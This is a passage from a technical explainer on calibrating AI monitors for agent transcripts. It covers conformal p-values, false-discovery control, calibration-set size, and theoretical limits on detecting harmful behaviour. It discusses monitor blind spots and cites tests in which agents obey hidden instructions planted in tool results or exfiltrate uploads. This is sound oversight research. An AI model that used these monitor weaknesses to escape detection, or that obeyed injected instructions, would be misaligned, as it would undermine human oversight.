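The limit also applies to normal traffic as a whole, so some kinds of normal transcript can have a higher false-alarm rate than others. Suppose 80% of a company's normal transcripts are coding sessions and 20% are research sessions. A detector that flags 1% of the coding sessions and 21% of the research sessions has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. *GridAnchor* handles this by sorting claims into six classes, such as forecasts of electricity demand and statements about voltage, and calibrating each class separately. The limit then holds within each class, but every class needs enough calibration examples of its own.

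### Many turns from one user

Transcripts often contain many turns from the same user or many steps from the same task. Treating each turn as a separate calibration example breaks exchangeability, because turns from one user resemble each other more than they resemble other users' turns.

Suppose a company calibrates on 950 turns, 50 from each of 19 users. In an extreme case, the score depends only on a user's writing style, so all 50 of a user's turns get the same score. A new turn then arrives from a twentieth, equally ordinary user. There is a 1 in 20 chance that this user has the highest score of the 20, in which case the p-value is 1/951, or about 0.001. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the detector therefore flags the new user's turn with probability 5%, five times what the company intended.

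The company counted 950 examples in the formula, but it had only 19 old users to compare a new user with. If it had picked one turn at random from each user, the ranks would have been fair and the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/20. The company would then have seen that it had too little data for a 1% limit.

Another problem arises even when the p-value for every step is valid. A reviewer usually deals with a whole task, and a task with many steps has many chances to trigger an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal task as

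1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the false-alarm rate per step and k is the number of steps, if steps trigger alarms independently. A 5% rate per step becomes 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. When steps are not independent, the figure for ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do.

The solution is to calibrate on the same unit that triggers the alarm. The developer can give each run one score, such as the highest score among its steps, and compare it with normal runs scored the same way. The rank argument then applies to runs, regardless of how the steps within them are related. 1,000 steps from 20 runs therefore count as 20 calibration examples.

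### The average and the set in hand

The 5% in the rank argument is an average over which normal examples ended up in the calibration set and which one arrives next. A company usually draws its calibration set once and then uses it for months. If that set happens to contain unusually bland transcripts, the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise too many false alarms until the company replaces the set.

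Bates and colleagues put this in terms of researchers. If many researchers each collected their own calibration set, their false-alarm rates would average at most 5%, but that does not tell any one of them much about their own detector. When the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a known distribution,

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋

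The false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with mean ℓ/(n + 1). For 99 examples and a 5% limit, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), so about 44% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 5%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 9%. With 999 examples, nearly half of calibration sets still exceed 5%, but only one in 20 exceeds about 6.2%. A larger calibration set makes overshoots smaller but not less frequent.

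Stricter limits need more calibration data, because the spread of the false-alarm rate relative to the limit is roughly proportional to 1/√(nt), where n is the number of calibration examples and t is the limit. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration examples, a detector with a 10% limit is very unlikely to have a false-alarm rate above 12%, but one with a 1% limit could quite possibly have a rate above 1.5%.

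They therefore propose adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee, which they call *calibration-conditional validity*. The developer chooses a probability, such as 90%, that the calibration set will be one for which the false-alarm limit holds at every threshold at once. The adjustment raises every small p-value to allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The detector then misses more anomalies, since an anomaly has to stand out more to be flagged.

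### Why 59 normal runs are the minimum

A developer who needs only one threshold can set it at the highest score from m independent normal runs. The developer then needs at least 59 runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. To see why, let c be the score that exactly 5% of normal runs exceed. The false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below c, which means that all m calibration runs scored below c. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59.

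For a limit α and an allowed failure probability δ, Gao gives the general requirement as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table compares this with the smallest calibration set for which an ordinary conformal p-value can trigger an alarm at all.

| False-alarm limit | Runs needed, average guarantee | Runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

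With fewer than 59 normal runs in the calibration set, the only threshold that meets the requirement is infinite, so the detector never raises an alarm. With exactly 59, an anomaly must score higher than all of them to be flagged, which could be difficult if one of those runs was very odd.

More data allow a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the false-alarm rate follows the same Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution as before. The developer can choose the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the limit on the false-alarm rate. With 100 runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the second-highest score, whereas a guarantee on only the average false-alarm rate would allow the fifth-highest.

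These calculations require independent runs, and Gao warns that exchangeability is not enough. Exchangeability is enough for the rank argument, but raising 0.95 to the 59th power is valid only if one run's score carries no information about another's.

### Four tests of calibrated alarms

Gao applied this method to four collections of language-model data. The detectors were supervised classifiers trained on labelled activations, but the calibration works the same way for any score. The first collection contained high-stakes requests, and the second contained requests that a small Llama model might refuse. The third used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads tool results containing hidden instructions, and the detector had to predict whether the agent would obey them. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent does tasks in a web browser, and the detector had to predict failure.

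| Data | Calibration units | False alarms, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The web-browsing data contained only 23 independent normal units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so Gao's system set no threshold. It raised no false alarms, but Gao rightly does not count that as a success.

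On AgentDojo, the detector flagged 14 of 75 normal cases (19%) at a threshold meant to allow 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing, and attributes the excess to a mismatch between the two sets. Several cases can also share a user task, so the 100 calibration cases may have been less independent than the calculation assumes.

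### Conformal detection inside language models

Gupta and colleagues built a detector that needs only normal examples, for two medical language models: EYE-LLaMA, which specialises in eye care, and MentaLLaMA, which specialises in mental health. Their score measures how easily the model's answer changes when parts of the network are switched off. For a given layer, they remove the most active neurons a few at a time until GPT-4o judges that the answer has changed in meaning. The score is higher when fewer removals are needed, which they expected for questions outside the model's speciality.

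They did this at three layers, which gives three p-values for each question. Using the smallest unadjusted would break the false-alarm limit. If the three were independent, the smallest would be at or below 0.05 for about 14% of normal questions. Multiplying the smallest by three and doubling the average are both valid ways to combine them, however the layers are related. With p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10, the first gives 0.03 and the second gives 0.10. The developer has to choose one before seeing the results.

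Gupta and colleagues tested limits on the false-alarm rate from 0 to 50%. The measured rate stayed within every limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded some of the higher limits for MentaLLaMA. They attribute the excess to shortcomings in the calibration data. Even with a perfectly representative calibration set, the rate can exceed the limit by chance, because the guarantee holds only on average.

In *From Actions to Understanding* (April 2026), Kaur, Padhi and colleagues applied the method to an agent, looking for signs in its activations that a task was going wrong. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older and fairly small model, to act in two text-based simulations. ScienceWorld contains simple science experiments, and ALFWorld contains household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

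A failed run can still contain good steps, so Kaur and colleagues estimated how well each step had gone by having the agent finish the task from that step several times and averaging the final rewards. They then computed two conformal p-values for this average, one against steps known to be successful and one against steps known to be failures. With both limits at 10%, they labeled a step a success if its average reward was plausible for a success (p ≥ 0.1) and implausible for a failure (p < 0.1), and a failure in the opposite case. They left a step unlabeled if its average reward was plausible for both or for neither.

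For ScienceWorld, they used 889 of 1,443 example runs to train the agent and divided the rest equally between training the detectors and calibration. Each detector was a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Separate probes covered each step from the second to the tenth.

At the four layers Kaur and colleagues reported, the probes' accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones and 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. The test sets for individual steps were probably small, since every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 examples per step. They also tried shifting the agent's activations towards the "success" direction at the third step, which raised the agent's accuracy on ScienceWorld by 1.1%.

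The conformal guarantee in this study covers only the labels. If the calibration steps are exchangeable with the new ones, a successful step has at most a 10% chance of being labelled a failure, and a failed step has at most a 10% chance of being labelled a success. Calibration required examples of both successes and failures, so the method is not unsupervised.

The guarantee does not cover the probes, which are ordinary classifiers trained on those labels and would do the monitoring. Kaur and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy, but the method does not limit how often a probe flags a successful step. To get such a limit, a developer would have to apply the finished probe to a fresh set of successful runs and compute p-values from its scores.

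## What happens when millions of transcripts are tested?

At a fixed false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms grows with the number of transcripts tested. Suppose a company tests 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector flags 0.1% of normal transcripts and half of harmful ones. Reviewers receive about 1,000 false alarms and 5 harmful transcripts, while the other 5 harmful transcripts go unflagged. At ten minutes per transcript, the review takes nearly 170 hours.

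A higher detection rate barely changes this workload. Catching all ten would add only five true alarms to the thousand false ones, whereas lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 of the false ones. *ConformalGuard* makes the same point about phishing filters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, analysts can receive 500 legitimate emails a day, and when phishing is rare, this rate determines their workload far more than the detection rate does.

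Reading 200 normal transcripts to find each harmful one might be worthwhile for attempted sabotage but a waste of time for minor shortcuts. A company could also decide how many transcripts its reviewers can read each week and give them the highest-scoring ones. That requires no p-values, but the company can't estimate in advance how many flags will be false.

### Limiting the share of false flags

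The *false discovery proportion* is the share of flagged transcripts that are normal, or zero if the detector flags nothing. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of that proportion. In the example above, the false discovery rate is about 99.5%, even though the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen limit a. For a batch of m transcripts, it works as follows:

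1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ ak/m.
3. Flag the k transcripts with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

With ten transcripts and a limit of 10%, the procedure compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with cut-offs of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Suppose the five smallest are 0.004, 0.018, 0.033, 0.036 and 0.080, and the rest are above 0.2. The fourth is the last one below its cut-off, which is 0.04, so the procedure flags that transcript and the three with smaller p-values, even though the third p-value is above its own cut-off of 0.03.

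The rule is based on an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If nearly all m transcripts are normal, about mt of them will have p-values of t or less by chance. If k transcripts are flagged for having p-values that low, the false share is roughly mt/k. In the example, this is 10 × 0.036/4 = 9% for four flags and 10 × 0.080/5 = 16% for five.

### One calibration set for every test

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same n calibration examples. If those examples happen to have unusually low anomaly scores, all the p-values will be too small.

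Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds under this dependence. Conformal p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that when one normal example has a larger p-value, the others are more likely to have larger ones too. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already shown that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence. The false discovery rate is therefore at most a multiplied by the share of transcripts that are normal.

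A batch with no harmful transcripts helps show why the shared calibration set does so little harm to false discovery rate control. Every flag in such a batch is false, so the false discovery proportion is 1 if the detector flags anything and 0 otherwise. The false discovery rate is therefore the probability of at least one flag. If the calibration transcripts are unusually ordinary, the detector may raise fifty false flags instead of one, but the proportion is still 1.

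The proof requires the normal examples to be independent of one another and of the calibration data. *GridAnchor* applies the procedure to agents' claims about an energy system and calls independence an idealisation, because claims made at the same step share the same physics. It therefore also checks the error rates empirically. Independence is likewise an idealisation for transcripts from the same user or task.

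Other ways of combining p-values are less robust. Fisher's combined test checks whether a batch contains any anomalies, which might help detect a group of agents that each look only slightly odd. It sums −2 log p over the batch's m transcripts and raises an alarm if the total is too high for m independent p-values.

For conformal p-values, Bates and colleagues calculate that the terms for any two normal examples have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. This correlation is tiny, but it affects every pair, so with m test examples it multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n. With three times as many test as calibration examples, the standard deviation doubles. A threshold meant to be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean is then only 0.82 above it, and the error rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

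The error rate approaches 50% as the batch grows. With a million test transcripts and 10,000 calibration transcripts, it would be about 43%. These rates are averages over calibration sets, and some sets give much higher rates. Even with only three times as many test examples as calibration examples, one calibration set in ten gives an error rate above about 72%. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test, which a company can still use on whole batches.

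### The resolution limit

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a different problem with rare harms. To flag k transcripts, it needs p₍ₖ₎ ≤ ak/m. Since no conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), this is possible only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ ak/m, or n + 1 ≥ m/(ak)

With a million transcripts and a 10% limit, flagging one transcript requires n + 1 to be at least 10,000,000, and flagging a hundred requires it to be at least 100,000. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) derives the same requirement for selecting safe guide molecules in gene editing. Selecting one guide from 2,000 candidates at a 10% limit requires 19,999 validated calibration guides, and the public dataset the paper considers contains ten.

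With too few calibration examples, the procedure must flag either a long list or nothing. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) analyzes what happens when there are fewer true targets than entries in the shortest possible list. The table applies the result to a million transcripts, 10 of them harmful, under a 10% limit.

| Calibration examples | Shortest possible list | Highest possible chance of flagging anything |
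|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1,000 | 10.1% |
| 99,999 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 999,999 | 10 | No useful bound |
| 9,999,999 | 1 | No useful bound |

In the second row, any nonempty list has at least 100 transcripts, of which at most 10 are harmful, so at least 90% of its flags are false. The false discovery rate is an average that counts empty lists as zero. To keep it within 10%, the procedure can produce a nonempty list at most 0.10/0.90 = 11.1% of the time. The average detection rate is therefore also at most 11.1%.

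This bound holds even for a detector that ranks all ten harmful transcripts above every normal one, and the actual chance can be much lower. With 99,999 calibration examples, the list would be long enough only if about 90 normal transcripts also outscored the whole calibration set, but on average only about ten would. If normal scores are independent and have no ties, this detector would return a non-empty list in only about one batch in 5,000.

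Choi also gives a minimum number of calibration examples for very large batches, which depends on how common the targets are. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a detector needs at least 900 examples to have any chance of catching nearly all of them at a 10% limit. If 10 in a million are harmful, the same formula gives about 900,000. A company with heavy traffic could collect that many transcripts, but people could hardly check that they were all normal.

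Splitting the traffic into smaller batches lets the procedure flag a single transcript, but many of the flags can be false. With 99,999 calibration examples, batches of 10,000 are small enough. Over 100 such batches, however, about ten normal transcripts would outscore the whole calibration set and be flagged. If the traffic also contained ten harmful transcripts, about half of all flags would be false, even with a perfect detector. Each batch would still meet its 10% limit, because most batches would have no flags at all.

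Another idea is to randomise the p-values. If A calibration scores are above the new score and there are no ties, the randomised p-value is

p = (A + U)/(n + 1)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the minimum, and Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg limit still holds if each transcript gets its own independent random number. They also conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

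In the million-transcript example, a transcript that outscores all 9,999 calibration examples gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.0001. To be flagged alone, it needs a p-value of 0.0000001 or less, which happens one time in a thousand. About 100 normal transcripts will also outscore the calibration set, and each has the same chance of getting a p-value that low. Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores can break the false-alarm limit, even for a single normal example.

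The adjusted p-values that protect against an unlucky calibration set make the shortage worse. In the version described earlier, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is about 4.6/n, so flagging a single transcript in a million at a 10% limit would take about 46 million calibration examples instead of 10 million.

### Bounds on the flags in hand

The false discovery rate is an average over many possible batches and calibration sets, but a reviewer has only one list. With a 10% rate, one list in ten could be entirely false while the other nine contain no false flags. The guarantee also holds only if the company chooses the limit before it sees the results. If the company raises the limit from 5% to 10% because the lower limit produced few flags, the 10% guarantee no longer applies.

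*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems. It gives an upper bound on the actual false share at every threshold, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A reviewer can therefore pick a threshold after seeing all the bounds.

Their method uses the fact that, without ties, the joint distribution of normal examples' ranks does not depend on the data or the detector. A computer can therefore simulate it with random numbers. The method draws n calibration scores and m test scores, converts them to randomised p-values, and records what share fall below each threshold t. After many repetitions, it finds a curve G(t) that at least 90% of the simulations never exceed. If the detector flags R(t) real transcripts at threshold t, the bound on the false share is

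mG(t)/R(t)

If 60 of 1,000 transcripts have p-values of 0.01 or less, and G(0.01) is 0.018, then at most 18 of the 60 flags (0.018 × 1,000) are false, or 30%. Song and colleagues tighten this bound by estimating how many of the transcripts are normal and by using the fact that adding five flags to a list can add at most five false ones.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, a tenth of them outliers, the bounds held at every threshold in 96 of 100 repetitions, above the target of 90. Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who starts with a 5% limit on the false share and raises it five percentage points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The actual false share exceeded the analyst's final limit but stayed below the new bound.

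A bound that covers every threshold tends to be looser at any one of them. The full calculation for m transcripts also takes time proportional to m², or a trillion basic steps for a million transcripts. The bounds also can't compensate for too little calibration data. If 100 normal transcripts are likely to score higher than every transcript in the calibration set, no valid method that uses only ranks can certify that a short list drawn from the top is mostly harmful.

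### Steps and runs

False alarms accumulate over the steps of a run, so these calculations should count steps if a single flagged step triggers a review. If each of a million runs has ten independent steps and the detector flags 0.1% of normal steps, about 1% of normal runs contain a false alarm. Reviewers would have nearly 10,000 runs to check, compared with 1,000 if the detector flagged 0.1% of whole runs.

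Limiting the false discovery rate across steps does not solve this. Suppose a detector flags nine steps in one harmful run and one step in a normal run. Only 10% of the flagged steps are false positives, but half of the flagged runs are. Testing steps separately also makes m ten times as large, which raises the calibration requirement for a list of a given length tenfold. Giving each run a single score, as described earlier, avoids both problems.

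### High AUROC, few detections

Gao also measured how much the label-trained detectors caught in the October 2026 audit, whose false-alarm rates appear in the previous section. The combined monitors in the table use both activations and text.

| Data and monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
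| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

On AgentDojo, the agent obeyed a hidden instruction in 38 cases. The monitor with the highest AUROC (0.922), a secondary one that averaged activations over the whole request, caught none of them at the 5% setting. Gao's two main activation-based monitors, with AUROCs of about 0.80, caught one and two. At the 10% setting they caught 22 and 20, but their false-alarm rates were 20.0% and 18.7%. At that same setting, a monitor that used only text and other visible information flagged the same ones of the 38 cases as the combined monitor.

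Part of the gap arises because the AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, whereas each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set the thresholds using the highest score among each normal case's safe attempts. The highest of several scores tends to be well above a typical one, so an unsafe attempt needed a much higher score to trigger an alarm than to rank above an average safe attempt.

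The result also rests on few cases. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases, and labels it insufficient because it had 38. None of the 38 were caught, but the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%. When Gao recalculated using one attempt per case, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 0 to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. At the 5% setting, only four of the ten versions had enough normal cases to set a threshold.

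Training a detector specifically for low false-alarm rates may help. On the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where false alarms are at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and with a similar probe designed for the 5% setting, detection fell from 72% to 57%.

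## What does a limit on false alarms say about missed harms?

A limit on false alarms gives no useful bound on missed harms on its own. Conformal calibration can ensure that a detector flags at most 5% of normal transcripts on average, but the same detector might catch every harmful transcript or none. Bates and colleagues state their guarantee only for normal examples, so the calculation does not involve harmful transcripts.

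### Valid p-values from a random score

A detector that scores transcripts at random still has valid conformal p-values, so it meets its false-alarm limit. But with a 5% limit, it flags only 5% of harmful transcripts and would miss about 950 out of 1,000.

A score can also do worse than a random number. Suppose the score is the number of failed commands in a run, the threshold is 12, and harmful runs never have more than five. The detector will never flag a harmful run, even if the company accepts more false alarms and lowers the threshold to nine.

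Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for almost any score, there are anomalies that the detector flags no more often than normal examples. This is true even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. A score reduces a whole transcript to one number, so harmful transcripts can differ greatly from normal ones and still have the same distribution of scores.

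Suppose a company's agents upload files to 100 approved accounts, each equally often. An attacker takes over one account, and compromised agents upload everything to it. If the transcripts are otherwise alike, all uploads are equally likely under normal behaviour, so a detector that scores each transcript by its density does no better than chance. A rule that flagged uploads to the attacker's account would catch every compromised agent and flag only 1% of normal uploads, but somebody would have to know which account to flag. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify which anomalies they want a detector to find.

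### A ceiling on detection

Some harms are hard to detect even for a developer who knows exactly what they look like. Let P be the distribution of normal examples and Q the distribution of harmful ones, in whatever form the detector receives them. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|, over all events A

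The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. Now let A be the set of examples that a detector flags. Its false-alarm rate a is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A), so

detection rate = a + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ a + TV(P, Q)

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same ceiling for detectors of AI-written text. If the total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human-written text is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, no detector can catch more than 15% of the AI-written text. At that distance, a detector's AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595.

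A detector reaches the ceiling if it flags every example that is more likely under Q than under P, but this may cause many false alarms. Suppose normal and harmful examples differ in only one feature, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for normal examples and 1 for harmful ones. The distance is then 0.38. Flagging everything above 0.5 catches 69% of harmful examples, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ceiling is 39%, but the best possible detector catches only about 9%.

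An unsupervised detector can fall far short of a high ceiling. In the upload example, the distance is 0.99 because a detector that knew the attacker's account could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the density detector did no better than chance.

### What summaries and embeddings can lose

Most detectors process a transcript before they score it, and this processing can only keep the distance the same or reduce it. Let g be a summariser or an embedding model. If the detector flags a set B of outputs, this is equivalent to flagging the set A of all transcripts that g turns into something in B. The difference between the two groups' chances of being in B is therefore Q(A) − P(A), which cannot exceed TV(P, Q). The distance after processing is the largest such difference, so

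TV(g(P), g(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is a form of the *data-processing inequality*, and it also holds if the summariser makes random choices. Suppose 90% of harmful emails but only 2% of normal ones go to an outside address, and the emails are otherwise alike, so the distance between the two groups is 0.88. If the summaries leave out the recipient, the distance falls to zero, and no detector that uses only the summaries can do better than chance.

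Embeddings can still improve detection in practice, as the earlier image experiments showed. They cannot raise the ceiling on detection, but they can remove irrelevant variation and so bring a simple score's performance closer to it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried to measure how much information features lose. They trained a linear classifier on features from four image classifiers, using labelled examples of normal and anomalous images. Even with labels, the linear classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features, though a more flexible classifier might have reduced it somewhat.

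In a smaller example, a network's features lost a distinction that is obvious in the original images. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used a Mahalanobis detector on its features to find dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

Li and colleagues also tested the case where the features contain the information needed to detect an anomaly but the score gives it too little weight. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the anomalies to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of anomalies worsened detection of two others. A company looking for unknown harms could not choose the directions this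 way in advance.

### Pooling transcripts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues are more optimistic about detection when many examples come from the same source. Hundreds of posts might be enough to tell whether a social media account belongs to a person or a bot, even though one post may not be. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between a collection of human posts and a collection of bot posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number of posts needed for detection is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving TV requires about four times as many posts.

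In the Gaussian example, the best detector caught 9% of harmful examples at a 1% false-alarm rate. If all of a harmful agent's transcripts are harmful, a detector that averages the feature over 25 independent transcripts from each agent catches more than 99% of harmful agents at the same false-alarm rate.

Pooling helps much less if an agent rarely misbehaves. Suppose an agent acts harmfully in one run out of 1,000 and is otherwise normal. There is less than a 10% chance that at least one of its next 100 runs is harmful. Even a perfect detector that examined all 100 together could therefore flag this agent at most 10 percentage points more often than a normal one.

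### When monitoring finds nothing

A company that monitors its agents for months without finding any harm may be tempted to conclude that harm is rare. Whether it can depends on the detection rate. Suppose a share h of transcripts is harmful, the detector catches a share b of these, and reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they see. Each transcript then has probability hb of leading to a confirmed harm. If transcripts are independent, the probability that N of them lead to none is

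(1 − hb)ᴺ ≤ e^(−Nhb)

This is at most 5% when Nhb is at least log 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the detection rate is at least b, the company can therefore be 95% confident that

h < 3/(Nb)

For 100,000 transcripts, the bound depends on b as follows.

| Detection rate is at least | Harm rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 6 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 30 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 300 in 100,000 |
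| No known minimum | No bound |

The formula does not include the detector's false-alarm rate, so a company can know that its detector flags at most 5% of normal transcripts and still have no bound on the harm rate. More transcripts tighten the bound when b has a known minimum above zero, but they cannot bound the rate of a kind of harm that always scores below the threshold.

The random score's one advantage here is that it catches 5% of every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has imagined, so b is known to be 5% and the bound is 60 in 100,000. The company would get the same bound by reading 5,000 transcripts chosen at random and finding nothing. A better detector may catch far more than 5% of some harms but may catch none of others.

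The detection rate must therefore be a minimum for the harms in question. If a company's detector catches at least 90% of attacks similar to its test cases, finding nothing in 100,000 transcripts limits the rate of such attacks to about 3.3 in 100,000. That result does not limit the rate of unfamiliar kinds of harm. A later section covers how to estimate b.

Unreliable review weakens the bound. If the detector flags half of harmful transcripts but reviewers recognise only 60% of those, the overall detection rate is 30%, and the bound rises from 6 to 10 in 100,000. Dependence between transcripts can weaken it much more. In the extreme case where the 100,000 transcripts come from 1,000 agents and all of an agent's transcripts are copies of one another, the company has only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound is 6 in 1,000.

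### When can detection be learned?

The ceiling and the bound from silence both depend on information about harmful examples. Researchers have also asked whether an algorithm could keep both false alarms and misses low after seeing only normal data. Much of this work concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues studied the question formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also covers AUROC.

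In this theory, a *domain* is a pair of distributions, one for normal examples and one for anomalous ones. The algorithm knows which domains are possible, but it receives examples only from the normal half of the actual domain. If a share α of deployment examples is anomalous, the detector's *risk* is its overall rate of mistakes:

risk = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards of learnability. Both require that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, an algorithm given enough normal examples produces a detector whose risk is within ε of the lowest achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. Detection is *uniformly learnable* if, for a given ε and δ, the same number of examples is enough in every possible domain. It is *non-uniformly learnable*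 if the number may depend on the domain.

Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if a single rule can achieve both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. A detector can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything, but it usually can't avoid both if normal and anomalous examples overlap. The best compromise depends on how common the anomalies are and what they look like, which cannot be determined from normal data. Detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all domains, except in trivial cases.

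A detector can miss harms even when normal and harmful agents never produce the same transcript. Suppose there are a trillion and one possible transcripts. Normal agents produce a trillion of them equally often, and harmful agents always produce the remaining one. After a million normal transcripts, the company has seen at most a millionth of the possible normal ones, and it can't tell the harmful transcript from the normal ones it hasn't seen. Flagging every unseen transcript would catch the harmful one but would also flag almost every new normal transcript.

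Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap can be unlearnable when the family of possible detectors has limited complexity, such as neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, over the set of all domains without overlap, it is unlearnable even with unrestricted detectors and by the non-uniform standard. If α is the fraction of examples that are anomalous, then for any algorithm there are domains where the expected risk stays above, at or arbitrarily close to α(1 − α). When 1% of examples are anomalous, this is 0.99%, compared with 1% for a detector that flags nothing.

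Labels can make the same problem easy. One of Garov and Chaudhuri's proofs uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A single labelled anomaly would reveal the exception, but normal examples alone may never reveal it. The proof disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that anomaly detection should work for any family of rules if supervised learning works for it and some rule in it makes no mistakes.

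Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*. Ten transcripts can be divided into normal and harmful ones in 1,024 ways. If each division matches some possible domain, learning that three transcripts are normal does not settle the status of the other seven. The theorem rules out uniform learning when every division is possible for arbitrarily large sets of transcripts and the assumptions restrict only which examples can occur, not how often. Some assumption about what harm looks like therefore has to exclude most of the divisions.

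### Assumptions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues show that when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, detection can be learned if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the detector family is rich enough. The number of possible texts of limited length is finite, but so large that the result is of little practical help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250,000 possible transcripts of 50,000 tokens.

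Assumptions about the shape of the data are more useful. The table below lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results, all of which also assume that normal and anomalous examples do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between normal and anomalous examples | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
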